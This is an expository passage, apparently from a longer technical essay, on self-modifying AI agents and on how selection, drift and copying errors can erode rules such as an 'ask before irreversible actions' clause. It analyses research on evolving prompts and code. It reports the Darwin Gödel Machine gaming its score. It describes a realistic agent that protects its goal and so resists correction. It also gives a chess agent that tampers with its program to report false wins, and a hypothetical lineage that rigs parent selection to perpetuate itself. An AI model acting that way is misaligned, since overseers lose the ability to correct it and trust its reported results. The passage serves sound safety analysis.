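| 0.001 | 49.5% | 47.5% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

An instruction that slightly lowers performance can therefore survive early in a search and disappear as the temperature falls. *DLPO* (2025) applies this acceptance formula to written prompts and uses accuracy on the training examples as the score, so any instruction that lowers that accuracy is at the same disadvantage, whatever its purpose.

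Annealing is less useful when a language model proposes the changes. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 revise a short list of rules for diagnosing breast cancer from cell measurements. The starting rules were right on 86.0% of test cases. Averaged over three runs each, hill climbing reached 95.9% in about three rounds, and annealing reached 94.1% in about seven. Li argues that the model's proposals were already sensible and close together, so there were few local optima to escape. When possible losses are small compared with T, annealing accepts almost every change and becomes a random walk. In Li's first round, a change that got one more validation case wrong had about an 85% chance of being accepted.

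### Step sizes that change themselves

People set the cooling schedule in annealing. In some evolution strategies, which are methods for adjusting a list of numbers by random steps, the size of the steps also evolves. The original version, from 1965, compared one parent with one child and kept the better, as Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. Later versions attach a step size s to each parent and change it first:

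s′ = s · exp(cz)

x′ = x + s′ε

Here x is one of the numbers, z and ε are random draws from a bell curve centered on zero, and c is a constant. With s = 0.10 and c = 0.3, a draw of z = 1 raises the step size to 0.135, and z = −1 lowers it to 0.074. The parent usually produces several trial children, and the best one replaces the parent and keeps the step size that produced it.

Selection acts on the step size indirectly, through how well the resulting children do, so large steps tend to survive when the agent is far from a good solution and small ones when it is close. People choose the starting value and c, but not how fast the agent will change later. An agent that has made tiny edits for a year could speed up after its surroundings change, even if nobody changes a setting. An operator who wants a speed limit has to put it in the fixed part. Promptbreeder's mutation-prompts evolve in a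 similar way, through the success of the changes they make.

### Perturbing the weights of language models

A model with billions of weights seems a poor candidate for random steps, because almost every direction has nothing to do with the task. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless used them to train whole language models with only 30 trial copies per round. They set the step size by hand. Each copy gets its own random nudge to every weight, and the algorithm scores the copies, discards them and updates the one lasting model:

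θ′ = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ

N is the number of copies, εᵢ is copy i's nudge before scaling by the step size, and α sets the size of the update. Zᵢ is copy i's reward minus the average reward of all the copies, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. The table shows the calculation for one weight and three copies, with made-up numbers.

| Copy | Nudge ε | Reward | Z | Z × ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
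| 1 | +0.8 | 0.60 | +1.22 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.1 | 0.40 | −1.22 | 1.35 |

The last column averages 0.78, so with α = 0.0005 the weight rises by 0.00039. Copy 1 moved up and did well, while copy 3 moved down and did badly, and both results push the weight up. The calculation doesn't use the original model's score, so the update would be the same even if the original scored 0.70, better than all three copies. The algorithm also doesn't check that the new model is better than the old one before continuing.

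Dailey and colleagues found that this situation is common in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, on small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through, every copy in nearly every round did worse than the model it came from, yet the model kept improving. Their explanation is that a large random step damages a trained model in almost any direction. Random steps in a space with billions of dimensions all have nearly the same length, so they damage every copy by a similar amount, and the remaining differences still show which directions are better. Averaging the copies then cancels much of the irrelevant movement. Smaller steps produced some copies that beat the original, but training was slower because noise hid the useful differences. Someone who monitored only the trial copies would miss the model's improvement.

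It is less clear how well the method compares with ordinary training. Qiu and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. Averaged over seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points and GRPO by about 21. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.4% for GRPO and 53.0% for evolution strategies with a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. That model had reached only 14.8% with GRPO in the earlier study. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from a weak GRPO baseline, though the random method is clearly competitive.

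Even random guessing can improve a model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, describe an algorithm that tries many random perturbations of a model's weights, keeps the best and combines their answers. They argue that a large model has many close variants that are better at particular tasks. But some of the apparent improvements are luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 perturbations and tested the best 20 on new math questions. On average, only about a fifth of the 20 still beat the original model, and for six of the 18 models, none did. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, added a random bias to the model's output scores instead of changing its weights. This worked as well or better on most reasoning tasks, which suggests that much of the gain comes from producing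 varied answers, selecting among them and voting.

### Side effects of random steps

Qiu and colleagues tested a score that left out most of what people wanted. They rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for a question asking for a primary color, without checking whether the answers were correct. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the original model. Evolution strategies did not do this, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favor regions where many models with similar weights score well, so they are unlikely to settle on a trick that works for only one exact set of weights. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one task with four runs per setting, and evolution strategies could still find a trick that also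 works for models with similar weights.

Abdi and colleagues found a different problem when they trained a model on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Countdown accuracy leveled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy continued to fall, ending about 10% below its best value, while a model trained with GRPO stayed steady.

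Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain how this can happen. Random nudges move every weight, and in directions that don't affect the reward, nothing pulls the weights back. If reward had no influence at all, the weights would take a random walk, with an expected squared distance from the start of

α²Td/N

where T is now the number of rounds and d the number of weights. Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, 30 copies and a model with about 4 billion weights. After 100 rounds the formula gives a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.3. After 400 rounds, spread over four tasks, it gives 173, and they measured 173.0. GRPO had moved the weights by 1.8. So the model learned its tasks, but nearly all of the movement in its weights was what chance alone would produce.

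Over those four tasks, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose slightly to 78.3% with GRPO. Random drift evidently doesn't damage every ability, since the score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answers, rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that large drift doesn't have to cause forgetting. With evolution strategies, the models drifted 41 to 44 times as far as with GRPO but kept most of their other skills. In three models trained on school math, average accuracy on five other tasks changed by −0.5 to +1.5 points. Ba and colleagues attribute the forgetting in earlier studies to overfitting on small training sets. This is plausible, since Abdi and colleagues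 used 200 examples and Hoy and colleagues used 200 per task. But an agent that learns from its own recent work may also have only a few hundred examples, so the studies that found forgetting could be more relevant to it.

### The success-story algorithm

An evolution strategy never returns to an old update to ask whether it was a mistake. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a method that does. The agent has a policy, meaning the part that determines its actions, and some of those actions change the policy itself. Before each change, the algorithm saves the old values on a stack, a store in which the last item in is the first one out. From time to time it reviews the changes:

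1. It calculates the average reward per unit of time since the latest checkpoint, and since the checkpoint before that (or since the start, if there is no earlier one).
2. If the first figure is higher, the changes stay, and the algorithm adds a new checkpoint.
3. Otherwise it restores the policy from before the latest checkpoint, removes that checkpoint and repeats the comparison with the ones that remain.

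For example, an agent might have a total reward of 16 at time 40, 40 at time 80 and 50 at time 100. It set checkpoints at times 40 and 80 and changed its policy just after each of them. The review at time 100 uses these figures:

| Measured from | Reward since then | Time since then | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Time 40 | 34 | 60 | 0.57 |
| Time 80 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |

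The rate since time 80 is below the rate since time 40, so the algorithm undoes the latest change. The rate since time 40 is above the rate since the start, so the earlier change stays. The algorithm will test it again at every later review. Each test counts all the reward since the change, including reward from later changes that it made possible. This matters for an agent that is learning how to learn, because a better way of learning may increase reward only much later.

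However, the agent has only one history. If the purchasing assistant's suppliers all raised their prices at time 80, the algorithm would undo a good change, and if they all cut their prices, it might keep a bad one. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that each review generalizes from a single experience. They also note that an agent that never changes anything trivially satisfies the rule.

In Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph's *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (1997), the agent can also change the way it changes itself, and its policy helps determine when reviews happen. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) presents this influence over timing as an advantage, because the agent can learn to wait until it has enough evidence. However, this influence also gives the agent some control over its own test. One of Schmidhuber's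 later designs requires a mathematical proof that a change is useful, rather than a record of past reward.

### Changes that reward does not detect

Suppose a random edit deletes the purchasing assistant's rule about gifts, and the deletion has no effect on savings. Annealing accepts the edit at any temperature, because the loss is zero and the acceptance probability is therefore exp(0), or 1. Strict hill climbing rejects it because the score has to rise, but would accept the same deletion if the revision also added a useful line about discounts. The success-story algorithm likewise keeps or undoes all the changes between two checkpoints together, so a harmful change can survive because a useful one was made at about the same time.

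The same applies to a change of goal. An assistant that aims to save the company money and one that aims to report high savings will place the same orders and get the same reward as long as the savings figure comes from invoices they can't alter. None of these rules can then distinguish the two goals. The assistants would behave differently only once they could edit the invoices.

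## Programs that edit their own improvement procedure

Most systems that change their own instructions use a fixed, human-written procedure throughout a run. Promptbreeder is a partial exception because it also evolves its mutation-prompts. When a system can also edit the procedure, one change can affect every later change. Suppose the purchasing assistant can rewrite the routine it follows each Friday, and it saves time by reading only the invoices from its three largest suppliers. That week's orders stay the same, but the assistant stops learning about small suppliers, so its later revisions won't take them into account.

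A change to a program's improvement procedure is hard to judge because most of its effects come through revisions that don't exist yet. One approach is to require proof in advance that the change is worthwhile. The other is to make the change, test the result, and keep the old version in case the new one doesn't lead to further improvements.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program deals with the outside world, and another searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms, statements it takes as true, which describe the computer, the program's initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function. The utility function is a formula for how much the program can expect to achieve over the rest of its life,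 taking into account the time spent computing.

The searcher generates possible rewrites and possible proofs until it proves a statement of the form

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching)

The program then runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. The proof shows that switching now, including all the later rewrites this would lead to, is better than waiting, including every better rewrite the program might find later. A single proof therefore covers a change to the improvement procedure, a change to the way the procedure changes, and so on.

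The program only needs to prove which value is higher, not calculate either one. For example, it might prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine will save more time over its life than the edit takes. The best rewrite can also make the program simpler. Schmidhuber notes that if all the reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible, the program may delete most of its code, including the proof searcher.

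Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine has to ignore some useful rewrites. In practice, a more basic problem is that nobody can write the axioms, and even a valid proof is a poor guide to the real world if its axioms are wrong. To prove that asking five suppliers is better than asking three, the purchasing assistant would need axioms about how suppliers set prices and how its language model handles two more quotes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from programming. A tool for running tests looks useful to a coding agent, but it may confuse a model that learned to work with different tools.

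Requiring a proof doesn't protect the purchasing assistant's rule about gifts either. If utility is savings minus computing costs, the machine might prove that deleting the rule is useful, because a shorter prompt is slightly cheaper to run. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that accepts any rewrite that provably doesn't lower utility, so it could delete the rule even if doing so saved nothing.

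### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to fix and extend software. The agent is itself software, so it can work on its own code. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive, the store of earlier versions.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
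3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest versions get another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

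1/(1 + exp(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks that the version solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor gives more weight to versions with high scores, and the second gives more weight to versions that the system has explored little. The table applies the formula to a made-up archive of three versions.

| Version | Tasks solved | Working children | Chance of being the parent |
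|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 25% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 69% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 6% |

Version A is the best, but the system has already tried four variations on it, so B is more likely to be the next parent. C could also be chosen. This kind of archive is called open-ended because the search can return to any version and continue from there.

After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. These figures are useful mainly for comparing versions within the study. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct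 solutions. But the first and last agents used the same model, so the gain came from the code around it.

The agent began with a tool that could only view or replace whole files. The edits let later versions view selected lines and replace a single passage. Later versions also made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one component removed or changed. The Polyglot figures here come from the 50 tasks used during the search.

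| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best version is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. The line of descent that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two versions that scored lower than their parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line at the first of them. Letting the editor improve mattered less, since the score rose by 19 points when the starting agent wrote every edit, compared with 30 points for the full system. Some of the 11-point difference may reflect extra spending, because the full system cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 when the starting agent wrote the edits.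 The full system's result on Polyglot was stable across three repeats, which averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The best agent scored 38.0% on the small set of Polyglot tasks used to select it, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. A drop like this is normal when a search picks the top scorer on a few tasks. The gains transferred unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on that benchmark, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 36.8% on Polyglot, barely above the starting agent's 35.6%.

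The Darwin Gödel Machine could improve the agent that carried out the edits, but not the step that decided what to edit, which used the o1 model with the same instructions throughout. The design also relies on the task and the editing requiring the same skill. An agent may get better at reprogramming itself as it gets better at programming, but probably not as it gets better at writing poetry.

### Hyperagents

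*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent modifies the program, including the meta agent's own code. The modified program's meta agent then writes the next generation. At the start, the task agent was a single call to a language model, and the meta agent's instruction was just to modify any part of the code. The meta agent also received the results of earlier versions and the number of iterations left.

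The researchers tested this on two tasks at once. In paper review, the program had to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted or rejected a paper. In robot reward design, it wrote a reward function, which a separate algorithm used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. Each figure is the median of five runs, with a 95% confidence interval in parentheses.

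| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Starting meta agent writes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates how much the program learned about judging papers. The starting program scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. One later version that accepted 99% of papers got 49% right, so a program that fixed the format and accepted every paper would score about 0.5. The further improvement to 0.710 is still substantial, and the final score exceeds the 0.630 of an existing AI reviewer designed by people. In the robot test, the evolved programs almost always wrote rewards that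 made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system's rewards often only made it stand tall.

The two ablations, which are runs with one component removed, support the case for an editable meta agent and an archive, but they have limits. The interval for paper review without an archive extends to 0.560, so at least one of the five runs did fairly well. The fixed meta agent was very weak and usually failed to correct the answer format in 100 iterations. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is a tougher comparison, because people had written its fixed instructions for these tasks. Hyperagents had higher medians on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. The results are good evidence that an editable procedure can recover from a poor start, but they do not yet show that it beats one that people have designed well.

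Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the program had learned anything general about making improvements. They froze meta agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, and gave each one 50 attempts to build a program for a new task, which was to grade solutions to math Olympiad problems. Each program's score was the share of its grades that matched those of human experts.

| What came from the earlier runs | Score after 50 attempts |
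|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is the most direct evidence that the improvement procedure itself had improved. Again, the starting score was zero because of formatting, so part of what transferred may be a check of the output format. The benefit also seems to be more a better starting point than a higher final score. After 200 iterations with editable meta agents, programs that started from the earlier runs reached 0.640 and programs that started from scratch reached 0.610, which was not a significant difference. Improvement leveled off within a few hundred iterations.

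The evolved meta agents added tools that nobody had asked for, including a record of each version's scores and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one run, a memory entry described version 55 of the paper reviewer as too harsh and version 64 as better balanced. Version 66 then accepted 94% of papers and got only 52% right. In its notes, the meta agent attributed this to phrases such as "critical yet fair" and proposed explicit grounds for rejection and a rule to reject borderline papers unless their contribution was clearly valuable. The program had written itself a general policy on doubtful work because that policy seemed likely to match past decisions, and the score measured agreement with those decisions rather than the quality of the reviews.

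### What the program could not edit

Zhang and colleagues fixed the base model, the task data, the evaluation method and the number of iterations, and in the main runs they also fixed how parents were chosen. They did this for safety, to prevent the program from gaming its evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. They point out that every real system has some fixed boundary, even if that is only its hardware and objective.

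In a further experiment, the program could also edit the rule for choosing parents, which began as a random draw. In every run, the program soon replaced the random draw with a variant of a standard method, the upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to the scores of versions with few children. In some runs, it later added a check that increased exploration when progress slowed.

| Rule for choosing parents | Average score on papers and robots |
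|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Editable | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Designed by the researchers | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of these differences was significant, so the experiment mainly shows that a program can write a reasonable rule for choosing parents. But when a program controls that choice, scores on the fixed evaluation no longer fully determine which instructions spread. In this setup, the newest version in the archive chose the next parent. If a version wrote a rule that always picks the newest version, its child would become the newest, inherit the rule and pick itself in turn. That line of descent would continue whatever it scored, unless the rule was edited. Nothing like this happened in the experiment, and the researchers still used the fixed evaluation to choose the final agent.

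### Why a rational agent might protect its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent that wants to save money will expect to save more if its future self also wants to save money, so it has a reason to prevent a change of goal. Omohundro called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, and acknowledged some exceptions. The Gödel machine follows the same logic, since it may replace its utility function only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one.

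Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. They consider agents that can change their own utility function or their policy. An agent values a future by adding up its utility at each step, with later steps discounted by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

V = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + ...

The result depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge the future, and on whether it considers that changing itself will change how it acts. Suppose the purchasing assistant scores each week's buying from 0 to 1 and expects 0.6 a week. It could replace its goal with one under which every week scores 1. It would then have no reason to buy well, and its weeks would score 0.2 under the old goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a score of 1 every week adds up to 10.

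| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Value if it keeps the goal | Value if it changes the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming its behavior stays the same | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, with its changed behavior taken into account | 6 | 2 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, and the ignorant agent may change its goal by accident because it is indifferent. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

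The theorem doesn't rule out every kind of cheating. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a chess-playing agent that discovers a command for replacing its utility function. A realistic agent would not use the command, because doing so would make its future self stop trying to win. But it might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. Goal protection is also unwelcome if people wrote the wrong goal, because the agent would resist correction.

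### How goals can change without a decision

The theorem applies to an agent that knows what each change to itself will do. Real systems are far from this. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, parent agents were meant to produce better code editors, but only 51.3% of the new agents had basic code-editing ability. The system discarded the rest because it tested for that ability, but it had no such test for most of what an instruction might say.

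In an evolutionary search, the version that writes a change doesn't decide whether the change spreads. Suppose one version of the purchasing assistant would refuse to drop the rule about gifts if anyone asked. To cut costs, it writes a child with a shorter prompt and accidentally leaves out the rule. The child saves slightly more money, so it has more descendants, and the company eventually uses one of them. The parent may still be in the archive with its rule intact. No version decided to abandon the rule, and the parent's commitment to it made no difference once the child existed. Omohundro's argument could be right about every version and still fail to predict what the company ends up running.

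Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor Hyperagents shows a goal changing in this way. In both, fixed tests set the objective, and the edits were mostly about how to do well on those tests. In a separate experiment, however, the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its score.

The distinction between a decision and an accident is less clear when a language model makes the edit. A random bit flip involves no foresight, but a model reads an instruction before changing it and may predict the effect. The notes about the paper reviewer contained a diagnosis, a remedy and a target accuracy of 62 to 64%. That looks like a deliberate choice of strategy, even though people had set the goal of matching past decisions. However, the notes may not reliably explain why the model made the edit.

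A model could also protect a goal without having a utility function or influence over selection. If it consistently kept a certain line when rewriting prompts, the search would rarely produce a version without that line for selection to favor. The base model's weights were fixed in both systems, so the search could not remove such a tendency from the model. Researchers could test for one by turning selection off and having the model rewrite many prompts. If the line about the agent's goal survived more often than unimportant lines of similar length and position, the protection would come from the model.

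## The arithmetic of selection, chance and copying errors

An instruction can become rarer because the versions that contain it leave fewer copies, or because copying loses or changes it. The Price equation, from population genetics, separates these two effects. Price published the part about selection in *Selection and Covariance* (1970) and later extended the equation to every kind of change between generations. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* describes the equation as applying to learning and culture as well as genetics. It also applies to written instructions, as long as each version descends from an earlier one.

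### Selection and transmission

For the purchasing assistant, let z be 1 for a version that contains the clause "ask before irreversible actions" and 0 for a version that doesn't. The average of z, z̄, is then the share of versions with the clause. Each version leaves w copies, and Δz is the change in z from a version to its copies. E is an average over all parent versions, so the average number of copies is w̄ = E(w).

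The share of copies with the clause is the sum of z + Δz over all the copies, divided by their number:

new z̄ = E(w(z + Δz))/w̄ = E(wz)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Subtracting the old z̄ gives

change in z̄ = (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The expression in the first parentheses is the covariance of w and z, which is negative when versions with the clause leave fewer copies than versions without it. The Price equation is therefore

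change in z̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

Suppose half the versions contain the clause. They leave 0.8 copies each, and the others leave 1.2, perhaps because waiting for a manager's answer means fewer completed orders. If copying is perfect, the second term is zero. E(wz) is 0.4, w̄ is 1 and z̄ is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.4 − (1 × 0.5) = −0.1. The share of versions with the clause falls from 50% to 40% in one generation.

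In each later generation, the ratio of versions with the clause to versions without it is multiplied by 0.8/1.2, or two-thirds. Versions with the clause make up 31% of the population after two generations and 1.7% after ten. Nobody selected against caution itself. The equation contains only the number of copies, so it applies equally to the gift rule that disappeared earlier along with a harmful line.

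Gardner also writes the selection term as the slope of a straight line fitted to w and z, multiplied by the variance of z. For a clause that is either present or absent, the variance is z̄(1 − z̄), which is zero when every version has the clause. Selection therefore can't remove the clause until copying produces a version without it. Even then, the clause declines slowly at first. With the same fitness values, a clause in 99% of versions takes about 11 generations to fall to 50% and another 11 to fall to 1%.

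The selection and transmission terms can also have opposite signs. Suppose versions with the clause leave 1.1 copies and the others leave 0.9, but a fifth of the copies lose the clause. If half the versions start with the clause, selection adds 5 percentage points to its share and transmission subtracts 11, so a useful clause becomes rarer. Transmission can also preserve a clause that reduces the number of copies. If versions with the clause leave 0.8 copies and the others leave 1.2, but a check restores the clause in a fifth of the copies that lack it, its share settles at 60% instead of falling to zero.

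Some critics consider the equation empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's answer that the team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner agrees that the equation predicts nothing by itself, because it follows from the definitions of its terms, but defends it as a general definition of selection. For someone overseeing an agent, it is useful mainly as a list of what to measure: how many descendants are left by versions with a given clause, and how often the clause is copied intact.

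### Random drift

The number of copies a version leaves depends partly on luck. Random drift is the change this luck causes, and it is the only change that happens to a clause that affects neither fitness nor copying.

Suppose each of the ten versions in a new generation copies a parent picked at random from the previous ten. Population geneticists call this the Wright–Fisher model. Diversity can be measured as the chance that two versions differ, one having the clause and the other not. Two new versions have the same parent one time in ten, in which case they match. Otherwise they have different parents, which differ as often as any other pair in the old generation. Expected diversity D therefore falls by a tenth each generation, and for a population of N versions it is

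D after t generations = D at the start × (1 − 1/N)^t

After ten generations, about 35% of the diversity remains with N = 10, and 90% with N = 100. The expected share of versions with the clause stays the same, so a clause that starts in five of ten versions is equally likely to end up in all of them or in none. Reaching either outcome takes about 14 generations on average.

A clause with a small effect on fitness behaves almost the same way if the population is small. Suppose a clause starts in half the versions and lowers fitness by a fraction c. A standard approximation by the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives its chance of eventually spreading to every version as

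1/(1 + e^(Nc))

| Population | Chance that a clause costing 2% of fitness spreads to all |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 1,000 | about 2 in a billion |

Selection mostly decides the outcome in a population of a thousand, but in a population of ten chance does, so the smaller population is also more likely to lose a clause that helps. The influence of chance depends on how many versions leave descendants, which may be far fewer than the population contains. If an algorithm keeps 50 prompts but breeds only from the best one, all the new prompts inherit whatever neutral clauses that parent has.

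### The error threshold

Copying errors can eliminate even an instruction that helps a great deal. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed this in 1971 for long genomes. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain the result by comparing replacement rates. A document's replacement rate is the number of copies it leaves, multiplied by the share of them that are exact. Suppose an intact document leaves w₁ copies, of which a share Q are exact, while altered versions leave w₂ copies that all remain altered. Selection can keep the intact document only if

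w₁Q > w₂

If a document has L clauses and each has an independent chance u of changing in any copy, then

Q = (1 − u)^L

The table shows this for u = 2% and an intact document that leaves twice as many copies as an altered one. The last column, 2Q − 1, is the share of the population that stays intact in the long run.

| Clauses | Exact copies | Twice that share | Intact in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
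| 10 | 82% | 1.63 | 63% |
| 20 | 67% | 1.34 | 34% |
| 30 | 55% | 1.09 | 9% |
| 40 | 45% | 0.89 | none |

The limit here is 34 clauses, so selection can preserve a 30-clause document but not a 40-clause one. Even at 30 clauses, only about one version in eleven is intact at any time. Either halving the error rate or raising the advantage from twofold to fourfold would raise the limit to 68 clauses.

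Biologists call the loss of the best version an error catastrophe. Bull and colleagues emphasize that it differs from extinction, because the altered versions still reproduce. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* describes the population in Eigen's model as drifting through the possible sequences once the best one is gone. A population of agents past the threshold would likewise keep working, but under instructions that no longer matched the originals.

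### How text differs from Eigen's model

A policy that loses one clause out of 40 may work almost as well as before, whereas Eigen's model assumes that any alteration removes the whole advantage. If each clause contributes separately to fitness, each has its own threshold. With a 2% error rate, selection keeps a clause that raises fitness by 5%, because 1.05 × 0.98 is more than 1, but loses one that raises it by 1%, because 1.01 × 0.98 is less than 1. The document then keeps the clauses with a large effect on the score and loses the rest, rather than failing all at once. Bull and colleagues expect a similar pattern in genomes, with mildly harmful changes accumulating while the essential sites survive.

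The decline can still come in steps. In an example by Bull and colleagues, a genome with 40 sites has one level of fitness when perfect, a lower level with 1 to 4 changes and a still lower level with 5 to 14. As the error rate rises, the population goes directly from the perfect genome to the group with 5 to 14 changes, because the fitness advantage of the group with 1 to 4 changes is too small to offset its vulnerability to further errors.

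The simple model also leaves out repair. Bull and colleagues show that when altered versions sometimes change back, the best version never disappears and the threshold is no longer sharp. With text, an operator can restore a saved file, which is far more reliable than waiting for a lucky mutation. A language model may also write a lost clause back in, but mainly if the clause is advice the model would give anyway.

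Many wordings can express the same rule, and two clauses may cover the same case. This redundancy lowers the rate of harmful errors, but more for some instructions than for others. When errors are frequent, a less fit type that tolerates changes can therefore displace a fitter type that doesn't, which biologists call "survival of the flattest". Suppose an exact approval limit has a fitness of 1.5, but 40% of rewrites spoil it, while "be careful with large orders" has a fitness of 1.2 and only 5% of rewrites spoil it. Their replacement rates are 0.90 and 1.14, so the vague instruction displaces the exact one.

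Calculations and simulations support this theory better than evidence from living populations does. Bull and colleagues wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet demonstrated an error threshold empirically. Experiments give more direct evidence about documents that language models rewrite.

### How much language models lose

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merged them back into one. After 20 edits, the best three of 19 models had damaged an average of 25% of the content. That equals a loss of about 1.4% per edit, close to the 2% in the illustration, though these edits were much harder than plain copying. Newer models probably do better, since the share of content that OpenAI's models preserved rose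 from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months.

Longer documents lost more, as Eigen's formula would suggest. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) and 60% of documents ten times as long. The type of document also mattered, with 17 of the 19 models handling Python code almost without loss. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly changed it, and a changed spending limit, for example, is harder to notice than a missing one.

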